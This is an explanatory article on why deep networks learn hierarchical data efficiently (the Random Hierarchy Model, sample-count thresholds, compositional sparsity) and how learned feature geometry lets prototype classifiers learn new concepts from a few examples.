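Suppose a high-level symbol, say "pointed head", comes first in two of the three versions of class 1 and in one of the three versions of class 2. If both classes are equally common, an input that starts with a pointed head belongs to class 1 with probability 2/3. The pointed head has three versions one level down. Which version appears does not depend on the class, so an input that starts with any one of them also belongs to class 1 with probability 2/3. Groups that are versions of a different symbol will usually have a different probability. A learner can therefore sort groups into interchangeable sets by counting how often each group occurs with each class.

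With few examples, random fluctuations in the counts hide these differences. The threshold $P^*$ is the number of examples at which the differences become larger than the fluctuations, and a short calculation gives its value.

First, consider the differences, or the signal. Within one class, the group at a given position results from $L$ successive choices, which can be made in $m^L$ ways. There are $mv$ different groups, so on average $m^L/(mv)$ of these ways lead to any particular group. If the ways were independent, this number would vary randomly between groups and classes by a relative amount of

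$$\text{signal} \approx \sqrt{\frac{mv}{m^L}}.$$

In the example with 64 symbols, 262,144 ways lead to 64 possible pairs, or 4,096 per pair, and the relative variation is 1/64. So knowing one pair typically shifts the probability of a class from 12.5% to about 12.3% or 12.7%.

Next, consider the noise. Among $P$ training examples, about $P/(n_c m v)$ belong to a given class and have a given group at a given position. The relative fluctuation of such a count is one divided by its square root:

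$$\text{noise} \approx \sqrt{\frac{n_c m v}{P}}.$$

Setting the two equal gives $P = n_c m^L$. The vocabulary size $v$ cancels because a larger vocabulary makes each group rarer but proportionally strengthens its correlation with the class. Cagnetta and colleagues also did the full calculation without assuming independence and got the same result for large $m$ and $n_c$.

Gradient descent performs this counting automatically, at least in a simplified case. They analysed a two-layer network that sees only one group of symbols and has a separate input for each possible group. If hidden unit $h$ contributes to the score of class $\alpha$ with a fixed weight $a_{h,\alpha}$, the first step of training changes its response to group $\mu$ in proportion to

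$$\sum_{\alpha} a_{h,\alpha}\left(\frac{N(\mu;\alpha)}{P} - \frac{1}{n_c}\frac{N(\mu)}{P}\right),$$

where $N(\mu;\alpha)$ counts the examples of class $\alpha$ that contain $\mu$ and $N(\mu)$ counts all examples that contain it. With enough examples, interchangeable groups have nearly the same counts, so the unit responds to them in nearly the same way.

Applying the same weights at every position, as convolutional networks do, doesn't lower the threshold in this one-step analysis, because averaging over positions reduces the signal and the noise by the same factor.

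### The problem shrinks level by level

Once a network treats all versions of a part alike, each group acts as a single symbol. The sequence of 64 symbols becomes a sequence of 32, and the remaining task has five levels instead of six. Its threshold is $n_c m^5 = 262{,}144$ examples, which the training set of two million exceeds. The training set is therefore also large enough for the network to reduce the sequence to 16, 8, 4 and 2 symbols, and finally to the class. The lowest level is the hardest because its parts are furthest from the label and so have the weakest correlation with it. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) states more generally that the longest path between a group of symbols and the quantity to be predicted determines how many examples the whole task needs.

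Cagnetta and colleagues checked whether trained networks work this way. They replaced groups in an input with randomly chosen interchangeable ones and measured how much a layer's activations changed, relative to the change between two unrelated inputs. The ratio is close to 0 if the replacement barely changes the activations and close to 1 if it changes them as much as switching to an unrelated input. In convolutional networks, the ratio fell from high to low values around $n_c m^L$ training examples, for different vocabularies and numbers of levels. The second layer became insensitive to exchanges at the lowest level, the third layer to exchanges one level up, and so on, all at about the same training-set size. The test error also fell at that point. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, since a network could in principle have reached a low error without representing interchangeable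 parts similarly in its internal layers.

### Deep and shallow networks

The law describes deep networks that learn features. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained networks that lacked either depth or feature learning, and the number of examples these needed grew exponentially with the length of the input.

| Network | Result | Examples for the 64-symbol case |
|---|---|---|
| Deep convolutional, with filters that match the groups | Follows $n_c m^L$ | 2.1 million |
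| Deep fully connected | Needs about $s^L$ times more | 134 million |
| Two-layer fully connected | Needs a fixed share of all possible inputs | Of the order of $10^{57}$ |
| Deep convolutional, trained lazily | Error stays well above zero even with nearly all inputs | No useful number |

The last column extrapolates from much smaller tasks. The two-layer networks, for example, were trained on tasks with only two levels and groups of two, so each input had four symbols. The contrast is still clear, because as the vocabulary grew, the number of examples these networks needed grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs.

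The deep fully connected networks did not have the groups built in, so they had to learn which symbols belong together. They needed 64 times as much training data in the example, but the amount required still grows polynomially. Networks with enough layers for the task had roughly the same error regardless of depth.

Lazily trained networks, whose features hardly change from their random initial state, failed even with exactly the right architecture. With few examples, their error tracked that of the feature-learning networks because they can use some local correlations between groups and classes. But they could not use what they had learned to build the next level.

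### Compositional sparsity

The Random Hierarchy Model is a special case of a broader idea, compositional sparsity. A function is compositionally sparse if one can compute it in steps, each of which takes only a few inputs. For example, a function of eight variables may have the form

$$f(x) = g_7\big(g_5(g_1(x_1,x_2),\, g_2(x_3,x_4)),\; g_6(g_3(x_5,x_6),\, g_4(x_7,x_8))\big),$$

where each $g_i$ has two inputs. Tomaso Poggio and others have developed this idea into a theory of why deep networks work. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, a paper that Poggio co-wrote, represent the steps as a graph without loops and allow each step its own number of inputs.

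They bound the error with which a network can approximate such a function, given a limit $K$ on the size of its weights, multiplied across layers. For a function of $d$ variables that is only known to have a limited slope, a network with $D$ hidden layers can achieve an error proportional to

$$K^{-2/(2 + d(D+1))}.$$

For a compositionally sparse function with $L$ levels, $d$ is replaced by the largest number of inputs to any single step, $d_{\text{in}}$, and the error becomes

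$$K^{-2/(2L + (D+L)\,d_{\text{in}})}.$$

With 64 variables and the depths their theorems prescribe, halving the first bound would require the weights in each layer to grow by a factor of about 4.5 billion. If the function is a tree of two-input steps, a factor of 2.7 per layer is enough. These are upper bounds with unspecified constants, so the comparison is rough. Huang and colleagues also show that the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a single step, not with the total number of variables. They limit the size of the weights rather than their number, so the result covers networks with many more parameters than examples.

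According to earlier work, every function that a computer can calculate efficiently has a compositionally sparse representation. The theory therefore applies widely, but for the same reason, compositional sparsity alone cannot explain why some tasks are learnable and others aren't.

### Representing a function and finding it

Parity is a simple example of the problem. The label of a string of 64 bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if even. A tree of 63 two-input steps computes this exactly, so a deep network can easily represent it. But if the bits are random, no group of fewer than 64 bits contains any information about the label. The counts for different groups are therefore the same apart from noise, so they give gradient descent no initial signal. Cagnetta and colleagues cite earlier work showing that gradient-based methods cannot learn parity efficiently.

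They tested the same point by choosing the rules of their model so that every group was equally common in every class at every level. The inputs were still hierarchical, and the architecture of the convolutional networks still matched that hierarchy. Yet the test error stayed close to chance, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

This failure occurs even when the examples contain enough information to learn the task. In the 64-symbol example, the rules assign each of 64 pairs to one of eight symbols at each of six levels, so writing them down takes $6 \times 64 \times 3 = 1{,}152$ bits. By the earlier guarantee for compressible rules, about 40,000 examples are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that any such list of rules that fits them all is wrong on at most 10% of new inputs. This holds whether or not the groups correlate with the classes. A deep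 network needs about fifty times as many examples with random rules, and it practically fails with uncorrelated rules. The correlations therefore matter because they let gradient descent find the rules one level at a time, without searching through $2^{1152}$ possible lists.

Other training procedures can use the correlations more efficiently. When Cagnetta and colleagues alternated single steps of gradient descent with explicitly clustering similar groups, the threshold appeared to fall from $n_c m^L$ to about $\sqrt{n_c}\, m^L$.

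The claim that deep networks learn the model from about $m^L$ examples was first based on experiments and heuristic arguments. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of it for a convolutional network trained one layer at a time, starting with the layer closest to the input. Each layer learns to predict the class from the first group at its level, and its output approximates the probability of each class given that group. Interchangeable groups have the same class probabilities, so the next layer can use these probabilities in place of the hidden symbol. The main part of the proof shows that small errors in one layer do not grow out of control in the next.

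The proof also holds for rules that are not random, as long as groups that are not interchangeable differ enough in their class probabilities. However, the network is given the group size in advance, and the proof does not cover training all layers at once, which is what people do in practice. The other half of the claim, that shallow networks need exponentially many examples, remains a conjecture supported by experiments.

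### Ambiguous parts and flexible trees

The original model is much more regular than real data. All inputs have the same tree, so the fifth and sixth symbols always form a group. In a photograph, the head may be anywhere, and a leg may be hidden behind a chair. The model's rules are also unambiguous, whereas a small dark disc in a photograph could be a dog's nose or a coat button. The random rules also guarantee some correlation between small parts and classes. A real task may not have this, although fur probably correlates with "dog" much more strongly than a typical pair of symbols correlates with a class in the model.

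*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) relaxes two of these assumptions. Each symbol can expand into two or three symbols at the next level, so an input with six levels can have anywhere from 64 to 729 symbols, and the shape of its tree varies. The learner must therefore work out where each part begins and ends. It must also handle ambiguity, since two neighbouring symbols may form a group in one sentence and belong to different groups in another. In English, for example, "the complex houses" may be a noun phrase or a subject followed by a verb.

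Parley and colleagues propose a learning procedure that again starts from correlations between the class and short groups of neighbouring symbols, then uses larger groups to resolve the ambiguity of smaller ones. The predicted number of examples needed grows as a power of the number of rules and of the vocabulary size. They report that both convolutional networks and transformers matched this prediction quantitatively. But if the rules use too large a share of the possible groups, whole sentences become ambiguous, and even an ideal learner cannot classify them reliably. All parts in the model still have the same number of levels beneath them, unlike in real sentences.

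### Common and rare parts

In the original model, all versions of a part are equally common. The test error stays near chance until the training set approaches $n_c m^L$ examples and then drops sharply. But the error of real networks usually falls gradually, roughly as a power law in the amount of data.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, show that unequal frequencies can account for the difference. At one level of the hierarchy, they gave the $k$-th most common version a probability $f_k$ proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, similar to the distribution of words in a text. With as many classes as symbols, the network can recognise this version after about

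$$P_k^* = \frac{v\, m^{L-1}}{f_k}$$

examples. If $a = 1$, the tenth most common version appears 100 times less often than the most common one, so learning it takes 100 times as many examples. After a long initial plateau, whose length depends on the hierarchy, the error falls as $P^{-a/(1+a)}$. For $a = 1$, halving it takes four times as much data. Experiments with convolutional networks agreed closely with this prediction.

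If the same is true of dogs, a network would learn the common ears and noses first and continue to misclassify dogs with rare ones for a long time. The hierarchy reduces the number of combinations the training data must include, but at least in this model, the data must still include each part.

When the network instead predicts the next symbol, it learns small parts of the tree around the missing symbol first and larger parts later, so its error falls in steps even if all versions are equally common. Unequal frequencies change the details of this curve but not its overall exponent, which depends on the hierarchy. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) also found that learning happens in stages, in this case over the course of training. Transformers that predicted the last of four symbols learned a two-level grammar one level at a time when the grammar was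 dense, meaning it allowed a large share of the possible combinations.

### Evidence for hierarchy in images and text

All these results concern artificial data, so they explain how networks recognize real dogs only if photographs have a similar structure. In 2023, Cagnetta and colleagues did a rough check with the ten categories of CIFAR-10, assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 versions of each part. The law then gives 1,250 to 33,750 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This is weak evidence, because nobody has measured the number of levels or versions in photographs. With four levels instead of three, the range would be 6,250 to 506,250.

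A more direct test uses diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from data. Researchers add noise to an image, or hide some words in a text, and have the model restore the data. If the data have a hierarchy, the result should change in a distinctive way as the noise increases.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each part consists of three smaller ones, any two of which are enough to identify it, while one alone is not. If a share $p$ of the smaller parts is unknown, the share of unknown larger parts is

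$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

This probability is less than $p$ if $p$ is below one half and more than $p$ if it is above. Small differences grow over several levels. In a hierarchy of six levels and 729 symbols, the class is unrecoverable in 0.2% of cases when 40% of the symbols are erased, and in 99.8% when 60% are erased. A model that fills in the gaps would therefore change details but keep the class up to a critical amount of noise. Above that amount, it would often produce an input of another class.

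Favero worked out the theory for the Random Hierarchy Model, predicted such a phase transition, and reports confirming it in images and text. Data that form a few well-separated clusters can also show an abrupt change of class, so this change alone would not prove a hierarchy. Favero therefore also studied whether the changes in restored images and texts are correlated. If the model replaces a dog's head, the eyes, ears and nose should change together, while unrelated details would change independently. Correlations that extend over larger and larger regions near the transition would be more specific evidence for parts within parts.

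For language, there is also a quantitative test of the idea that learning starts when correlations exceed the noise. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens declines with the distance $n$ between them, as $n^{-\beta}$. With $P$ tokens of training text, the noise in such a correlation is about $P^{-1/2}$. A model can therefore only use tokens up to a distance of about

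$$n^* \sim P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

They also measured how quickly the uncertainty about the next token approaches its minimum as the context length $n$ grows, and found that it scales as $n^{-\gamma}$. Together, the two measurements imply that the model's loss approaches its minimum as $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$. They found $\gamma$ to be about 0.33 for a collection of simple stories and 0.27 for Wikipedia articles. The predicted learning curves matched those of two kinds of transformer on both datasets, with no parameters fitted to them.

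This is a strong result, but $\gamma$ was derived from the losses of trained models because estimating it directly would require far too much text. Different architectures did give consistent values. The formula also uses only the decline of correlations and uncertainty, not the tree itself, so the result supports the threshold argument more than it supports any particular hierarchy.

Several studies have found signs of parsing inside trained language models. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes one in which Zhao and colleagues identified parsing information in transformers similar to BERT, an early language model. But Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart cite experiments in which neither transformers nor older recurrent networks consistently learned a hierarchical grammar when a non-hierarchical one explained the training data equally well.

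## How a learned feature space makes a few examples enough

The features a network learns from one set of concepts are often useful for others. A network trained on dogs, lemurs and many other things may have features that respond to fur, long snouts and ringed tails. Those features also describe a coati, a long-nosed relative of the raccoon, even if the training data contained none. Learning "coati" then only requires finding the right region of the existing feature space. Learning a category from a handful of labelled examples is called few-shot learning, or one-shot learning if there is only one example. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes this as the transfer of knowledge to new tasks, a different kind of generalisation from classifying new inputs for an old task.

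The simplest method is prototype classification. The prototype of category $a$ is the average representation of its $m$ labelled examples,

$$\bar{x}_a = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\mu=1}^{m} x_{a,\mu},$$

and a new photograph goes to the category with the nearest prototype. Suppose a feature space has only two coordinates, one for ringed tails and one for striped backs. Two coatis at (8, 1) and (6, 3) have the prototype (7, 2). Two numbats, which are striped Australian marsupials, at (2, 7) and (2, 9) have the prototype (2, 8). A new animal at (5, 4) has a squared distance of 8 from the first prototype and 25 from the second, so the rule classifies it as a coati. The border between the two categories is flat and lies halfway between the prototypes. The rule is therefore a linear readout with weights $\bar{x}_a - \bar{x}_b$, but fitting it takes one round of averaging instead of gradient descent.

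### Accuracy on concepts absent from training

In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) tested how well this works on real photographs. They took a ResNet-50 trained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories and chose 1,000 others from the full collection of 21,840, leaving out broad ones such as "mammal". With the network frozen, they took every pair of new categories, computed a prototype for each category from one or five photographs, and classified other photographs from the pair.

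| Representation | Examples per category | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained ResNet-50 | 5 | 98.6% |
| Pretrained ResNet-50 | 1 | 92.0% |
| Raw pixels | 5 | 66% |
| Untrained ResNet-50 | 5 | 56% |

Guessing would give 50%. The untrained network has the same architecture and the same prototype rule, so nearly all of the success comes from feature learning during pretraining. Accuracy on new concepts also improved steadily as the number of pretraining concepts grew. The network can learn a new concept from five examples, but only after training on 1.28 million labelled photographs of other things.

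The 98.6% accuracy is also partly due to the task being relatively easy. There are only two possible answers, and most random pairs are very different, such as a gull and a pizza. Choosing among all 1,000 new categories, or between two similar species, would be much harder.

### The signal-to-noise formula

Sorscher and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts the error for each pair. The representations of all possible photographs of coatis form a cloud in feature space, the concept manifold of "coati". Let $x_a$ and $x_b$ be the centres of two such clouds and $\Delta = x_a - x_b$. A new example of category $a$ lies at $x_a + \varepsilon$. The two prototypes miss the true centres by $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because each averages only $m$ examples. The new example is nearer to the correct prototype if

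$$\tfrac12\|\Delta\|^2 + \tfrac12\big(\|\beta\|^2 - \|\alpha\|^2\big) + \varepsilon\cdot\alpha - \varepsilon\cdot\beta + \Delta\cdot\varepsilon - \Delta\cdot\beta > 0,$$

which one gets by subtracting the two squared distances and halving the result. The first term always favours the right answer. The second favours one category if the two clouds differ in size. The four products average to zero and act as noise.

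In high dimensions the sum is approximately Gaussian, so the error is $H(\mathrm{SNR}_a)$, where $H(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. Keeping the dominant terms and dividing by the variance of category $a$ gives

$$\mathrm{SNR}_a = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{S + (R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1)/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{m D_a} + \dfrac{O_b}{m} + O_a}}.$$

Here $R_a^2$ is the total variance of category $a$, meaning the average squared distance of its examples from their centre. The formula depends on four geometric quantities:

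- The signal $S = \|\Delta\|^2/R_a^2$ is the squared distance between the centres relative to the total variance.
- The bias $R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1$ is negative if category $a$ is more spread out than category $b$.
- The dimension $D_a = (\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis, counts the directions in which the examples vary substantially. It is 5 for five equal variances and 3.2 for variances of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1.
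- The signal–noise overlaps $O_a$ and $O_b$ grow with the variance of each category along the line between the centres. $O_a$ is $S$ times the share of $R_a^2$ in that direction, and $O_b$ is the same for the variance of $b$, still measured relative to $R_a^2$.

The bias and two of the noise terms are divided by $m$, so they shrink as examples accumulate. Only $O_a$ remains, because it comes from the new example and not from errors in the prototypes.

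Suppose two categories have equal total variance and no overlap, and the squared distance between their centres is 0.25 of that variance. The formula then reduces to $\mathrm{SNR} = \tfrac12 S\sqrt{mD}$.

| Dimension | Examples per category | SNR | Error | Error with the smaller terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.88 | 19% | 19% |
| 50 | 5 | 1.98 | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.88 | 19% | 21% |

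Five times as many examples have the same effect here as five times as many dimensions. The last column includes terms that the short formula omits. Kishida lists them in *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, a course paper that restates the derivation in Sorscher and colleagues' appendix.

Kishida's paper also clears up a confusion about the variance. Sorscher and colleagues describe each concept manifold as an ellipsoid with radii $R_i$ and define $R^2$ as the mean of the squared radii, although the formula seems to require a total. In the derivation, the examples lie on the ellipsoid's surface. An ellipsoid with fifty radii of 2 is a sphere whose points all have a squared distance of 4 from the centre, so the mean squared radius is the total variance. The mean must be taken over the directions in which the examples vary, not over all coordinates of the feature space, as the main text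 implies. The overlaps must likewise be shares of the variance. Kishida's overlaps are larger by a factor equal to the number of directions, which probably explains why the simulated errors fell below the predicted ones when there were many examples.

When two categories differ in size, one-shot learning can do worse than guessing on the larger one. Suppose category $a$ has twice the variance of category $b$, with the same signal of 0.25 and dimension of 50. In units of $R_a^2$, a new example of $a$ is at an average squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2 from the one labelled example of $a$, but only 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 from the one labelled example of $b$. The formula gives an error of 81% on category $a$. With five examples, the bias shrinks from −0.5 to −0.1 and the error falls to 12%. The same effect occurred in ResNet-50 with two flowers. After one example of each, the prototype rule classified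 87% of prairie gentians correctly but only 44% of plumbagos.

Sorscher and colleagues estimated the four quantities for pairs of new concepts in ResNet-50 and found that the predicted errors closely matched the measured ones. This is reassuring because the predictions assume that concept manifolds are ellipsoids, which real ones surely are not.

### Why high dimension helps here

High dimension reduces the error of the prototype rule, even though it makes covering the space with examples impossible. The rule classifies a new photograph correctly if the photograph is even slightly nearer to the right prototype than to the other, so no example has to be close by.

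In the simple case above, with one labelled coati, one labelled numbat and a total variance of 1, a new coati has an average squared distance of 2 from the labelled coati and 2.25 from the labelled numbat. These correspond to distances of about 1.41 and 1.5, so the labelled coati is only about 6% nearer. The difference between the squared distances averages 0.25, with a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{D}$. In 50 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.28, and the labelled numbat is nearer 19% of the time. In 500 dimensions it is 0.09, and the error falls to 0.3%, even though the nearest labelled coati is still 1.41 away and the examples cover the space no better.

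The fluctuations shrink because independent random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If coatis varied in only two ways, such as pose and lighting, a new coati could easily deviate from the average in the opposite direction to the labelled one, which would put the two unusually far apart. With hundreds of kinds of variation, the two coatis deviate in the same direction in some and in opposite directions in others, and the effects on the distance between them nearly cancel.

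However, this advantage requires spreading the same total variance over more directions. If a representation gains new directions of variation and keeps the old ones unchanged, $R^2$ grows in proportion to $D$, and the signal falls as $1/D$. Going from 50 to 200 dimensions in this way would raise the five-shot error in the simple case from 2.4% to 16%. High dimension alone therefore doesn't help a learner, as is the case with raw pixels.

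The dimension $D$ in the formula also differs from the intrinsic dimension. A curve that bends through fifty directions has intrinsic dimension 1 but can have $D = 50$. In principle, a feature space can therefore have both a low intrinsic dimension, which helps coverage, and a large $D$, which helps prototypes.

### Prototypes, stored examples and convex regions

Sorscher and colleagues reduced the ResNet-50 representations to their $D$ most variable directions, then compared the prototype rule with copying the label of the nearest stored example. The nearest-example method did better with few dimensions and many examples, and prototypes did better in the opposite case. The two methods tied at roughly $e^{D/10}$ examples, with the 10 fitted to the results. This gives 33 examples at $D = 35$, their estimate of the dimension of concept manifolds in ResNet-50, and 148 at $D = 50$. The nearest-example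 method is therefore still subject to the curse of dimensionality, which the prototype rule avoids by estimating only a centre.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people store concepts as prototypes or as individual examples. According to Sorscher and colleagues, experiments that favoured stored examples mostly used artificial concepts with few dimensions, where their theory also predicts that stored examples work better.

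A third method, the max-margin classifier, chooses the flat border between categories that lies farthest from the nearest examples. It matched the prototype rule up to about eight examples per category and outperformed it with more, because it uses the spread of the examples. The prototype rule loses that information by averaging, but this hardly matters when there are too few examples to estimate the spread.

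The prototype rule assigns each category a convex region, meaning that if two representations lie in the region, so does every point on the line between them. The method can work well only if the intended concept is roughly convex in feature space, which isn't guaranteed. The average of the representations of a chihuahua and a Great Dane might lie closer to the cats than to most dogs, in which case one prototype for "dog" would do worse than a separate prototype for each breed. Tětková and colleagues measured convexity in several kinds of trained network and reported in 2025 that concept regions were approximately convex for images, text and audio, and that further training on the labels generally made them more convex.

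High dimension also makes it easy to add a new category without disturbing old ones. Results called stochastic separation theorems state how rarely a random point falls on the far side of a suitable flat border. In *Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2021), the learner takes a trained classifier, averages the representations of a few new examples and draws a flat border perpendicular to that average, just far enough out to have all the new examples beyond it. Everything past the border gets the new label. If representations lie in a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions and the border is at distance $\theta$ from the centre, the probability that an old input changes its label is at most

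$$\frac{C}{2}\left[r\sqrt{1-\theta^2}\right]^n,$$

where $C$ and $r$ limit how densely the representations can cluster. For evenly spread representations, both are 1. With $\theta = 0.5$, the bound is 12% in ten dimensions, 0.04% in fifty and about 0.00003% in a hundred.

The density condition matters because if clustering raises $r$ to 1.2, the expression in brackets exceeds 1 and the bound is useless in any number of dimensions. Real representations are far from evenly spread, since a concept manifold in ResNet-50 varies substantially in only about 35 of 2,048 dimensions. The theorem also guarantees only that the classifier memorises the given examples and everything in their convex hull. To show that it generalises to new members of the category, Tyukin and colleagues further assume that the category occupies a ball in feature space and is not too dense anywhere within it, which is close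 to assuming that pretraining has already produced suitable features.

### How training produces this geometry

With labelled data, the loss itself draws each category together. The gradient of the loss $-\log p_y$ with respect to a representation $h$ shows that the steepest way to improve $h$ is to move it in the direction

$$w_y - \sum_c p_c\, w_c,$$

towards the readout weights of the correct category and away from those of the categories the network wrongly favours. The readout weights of the correct category move towards $h$ at the same time. All photographs of beagles are thus drawn towards the same vector, whatever the dog's pose or the background, while photographs of basset hounds are drawn towards another.

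If training continues long after the network has classified every training photograph correctly, this process can approach a limit called neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. In this limit, the representations of each category shrink to a single point. These points are all the same distance from their common average, and the directions from that average to any two of them form the same angle, with cosine $-1/(C-1)$ for $C$ categories. With three categories, the points form an equilateral triangle, and with 1,000, any two directions are almost exactly perpendicular. The total variance within a category is zero in this limit, so the signal in the formula is infinite and one example is enough.

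This limit applies to the training categories. In 2021, Galanti, György and Hutter connected it with transfer to new categories. It seems plausible that a network trained to ignore pose and background for a thousand categories would also ignore them for a new one. Sorscher and colleagues found that the geometry of their new concepts was largely similar to that of the trained ones, with slightly weaker signals and slightly larger overlaps. But if collapse were complete in a network trained to recognize dogs, every photograph of a dog would have the same representation, and no number of examples would be enough to learn the difference between a beagle and a basset hound.

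Contrastive training needs no labels. SimCLR, one of the networks that Sorscher and colleagues tested, learns from pairs of altered versions of the same photograph, such as two crops with different colours. For a version with representation $z_i$ and its partner $z_i'$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,\, z_i')/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,\, z_k)/\tau}},$$

where the sum covers the partner and the versions of all other photographs in the batch, sim measures how similar two representations are, and $\tau$ is a constant. This is the usual classification loss with every photograph as its own category. It directly produces invariance to cropping and colour, but nothing in it asks for two different beagles to be close together. In fact, it pushes them apart. They probably end up close anyway because crops of different beagles look alike, and a network biased towards simple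 rules cannot easily keep them far apart while mapping the crops of each one together.

CLIP uses captions as supervision. It trains one network on images and another on their captions so that each image's representation is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. If two photographs have captions that mention a beagle, training pulls their representations towards similar targets. The words therefore act as loose labels, and there are far more of them than ImageNet's 1,000 categories. In the tests by Sorscher and colleagues, both SimCLR and CLIP achieved high few-shot accuracy. Their representations had similar geometry to those of the networks trained on labels, and they tended to fail on the same pairs of concepts.

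A separately trained language model can also supply the prototype. Sorscher and colleagues took word vectors learned only from which words occur together in text. Using the 1,000 familiar categories, they fitted a rotation, a shift and a change of scale that mapped the vector for each category's name as closely as possible to the centre of its photographs in ResNet-50's feature space. They then mapped the names of the new categories in the same way to get their prototypes. These prototypes, made without any photographs of the new categories, gave 93.4% accuracy, slightly better than the 92.0% from one photograph.

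The prototypes made from names were further from the true centres than those made from single photographs, but they still did better. The photographs varied less along the line between two name prototypes, and this reduction in noise outweighed the weaker signal. The visual prototypes did better when they averaged two or more photographs.

### Errors that more examples do not remove

The overlap $O_a$ limits the prototype rule even with unlimited examples. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, August 2026) examined the rule with many examples. Each prototype averaged about 1,300 photographs from one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so this was no longer few-shot learning. The rule had to choose among all 1,000 prototypes for every photograph. With features from the largest DINOv3 network, which was pretrained without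 labels, it was right 85.5% of the time. A trained linear readout on the same features was only about three percentage points better.

The features were far from neural collapse. Avidan and colleagues define a category's radius as the typical distance of its examples from their centre, divided by the distance from that centre to the origin. The radii ranged from 0.4 to 4.3, so in many categories the examples were typically further from their centre than the centre was from the origin.

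To locate the source of the errors, they split each representation into the centre of its category and a residual, then applied a random rotation to the residuals of each category. The rotation preserves the centres, the total variance and the distances between examples of the same category, and removes only any tendency of the residuals to point towards particular prototypes. After the rotation, accuracy rose to 100%.

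The increase to nearly perfect accuracy was to be expected. DINOv3's representations have 4,096 dimensions, so after a random rotation only about 0.02% of a category's variance lies along any given direction. At the average radius of 1.5, a residual would have to be roughly 25 standard deviations from its mean to move an example across the boundary with a typical strongest rival category.

The experiment also doesn't show that the errors were avoidable. Choosing the rotation requires knowing the right category in advance, and the rotation removes even errors caused by real ambiguity. Avidan and colleagues got the same result with language models, including Qwen3, that predicted the next word in children's stories from 320 candidates. The largest Qwen3 model chose the right word 56.6% of the time before the rotation, which eliminated its errors even though several words are often equally plausible.

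The experiment does establish that the variation within a category is strongly aligned with prototypes. In the original DINOv3 features, about 1.4% of a category's variance lay along the direction of its strongest rival's prototype, some sixty times more than in a random direction. This alignment was concentrated on few rivals. On average, only 67 of the 999 other categories were ever the strongest rival for a photograph of a given category. About 14 of them accounted for 90% of its photographs, and a single one for more than half. Limiting the choice to the correct category and its six main rivals gave nearly the same accuracy as choosing among all 1,000.

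Many of the rivals are related to the category. The rivals of "leopard" include the snow leopard, jaguar and cheetah, and those of "flute" include the panpipe and oboe. Others appear in the same pictures, such as "plate" for "king crab" and "stage" for "flute". Among the Qwen3 words, the rivals of "forest" include "park" and "garden".

Dog breeds illustrate why such errors survive any number of examples. Some beagles have longer ears and shorter legs than others, and this moves their representations towards the basset hound prototype. Averaging more beagles locates the centre of the breed more precisely, but it does not bring the long-eared ones any closer to it. No comparable variation among beagles leads towards "truck". This is consistent with the finding by Wen and colleagues that telling breeds apart is much harder for a network than telling dogs from other things. (The examples that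 Avidan and colleagues list do not include dogs, so the basset hound is a guess.)

Larger networks were more accurate even though they did not form tighter clusters. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, accuracy rose from 41% to 57% while the average radius grew from 1.98 to 2.20. Accuracy improved because the variance shifted away from the prototypes of competing categories and the prototypes of similar categories moved further apart. The DINOv3 family showed the same changes, with accuracy rising from 70.6% to 85.5%.

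The distinction between total variance and variance in the direction of a rival also appears in recent theory. Avidan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti that explains few-shot transfer from self-supervised features through "directional neural collapse". A simple bound shows why the direction matters. If the prototypes are exact and $v$ is the variance along the line between two centres a distance $\|\Delta\|$ apart, Chebyshev's inequality limits the error to

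$$\frac{4v}{\|\Delta\|^2},$$

however much the examples vary in other directions. If the standard deviation along the line is a tenth of the distance, the error is at most 4%.

For a Gaussian distribution, the error in that case would be only about 3 in 10 million. The error for real networks lies somewhere in between, because unusual examples are more common than a Gaussian distribution allows. Avidan and colleagues derived a Gaussian formula for accuracy, but it consistently gave values that were too high. After they multiplied all radii by one constant per network, 1.316 for the largest DINOv3, the predicted accuracies of individual categories correlated with the measured ones at 0.95. However, this constant is fitted to the accuracies it helps to predict.

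### A different geometry in the visual cortex

Brains also appear to have representations from which a simple readout can learn new concepts quickly. Sorscher and colleagues applied the prototype rule to recordings from two areas of the macaque visual cortex, V4 and the inferotemporal (IT) area, which comes later in visual processing. The monkeys had viewed images of 64 artificial objects on natural backgrounds. With five examples per object, the rule told two objects apart with an average accuracy of 69% using the V4 recordings and 84% using those from IT. On the same images, it reached 80% using features from AlexNet, an older network, and 93% using those from ResNet-50.

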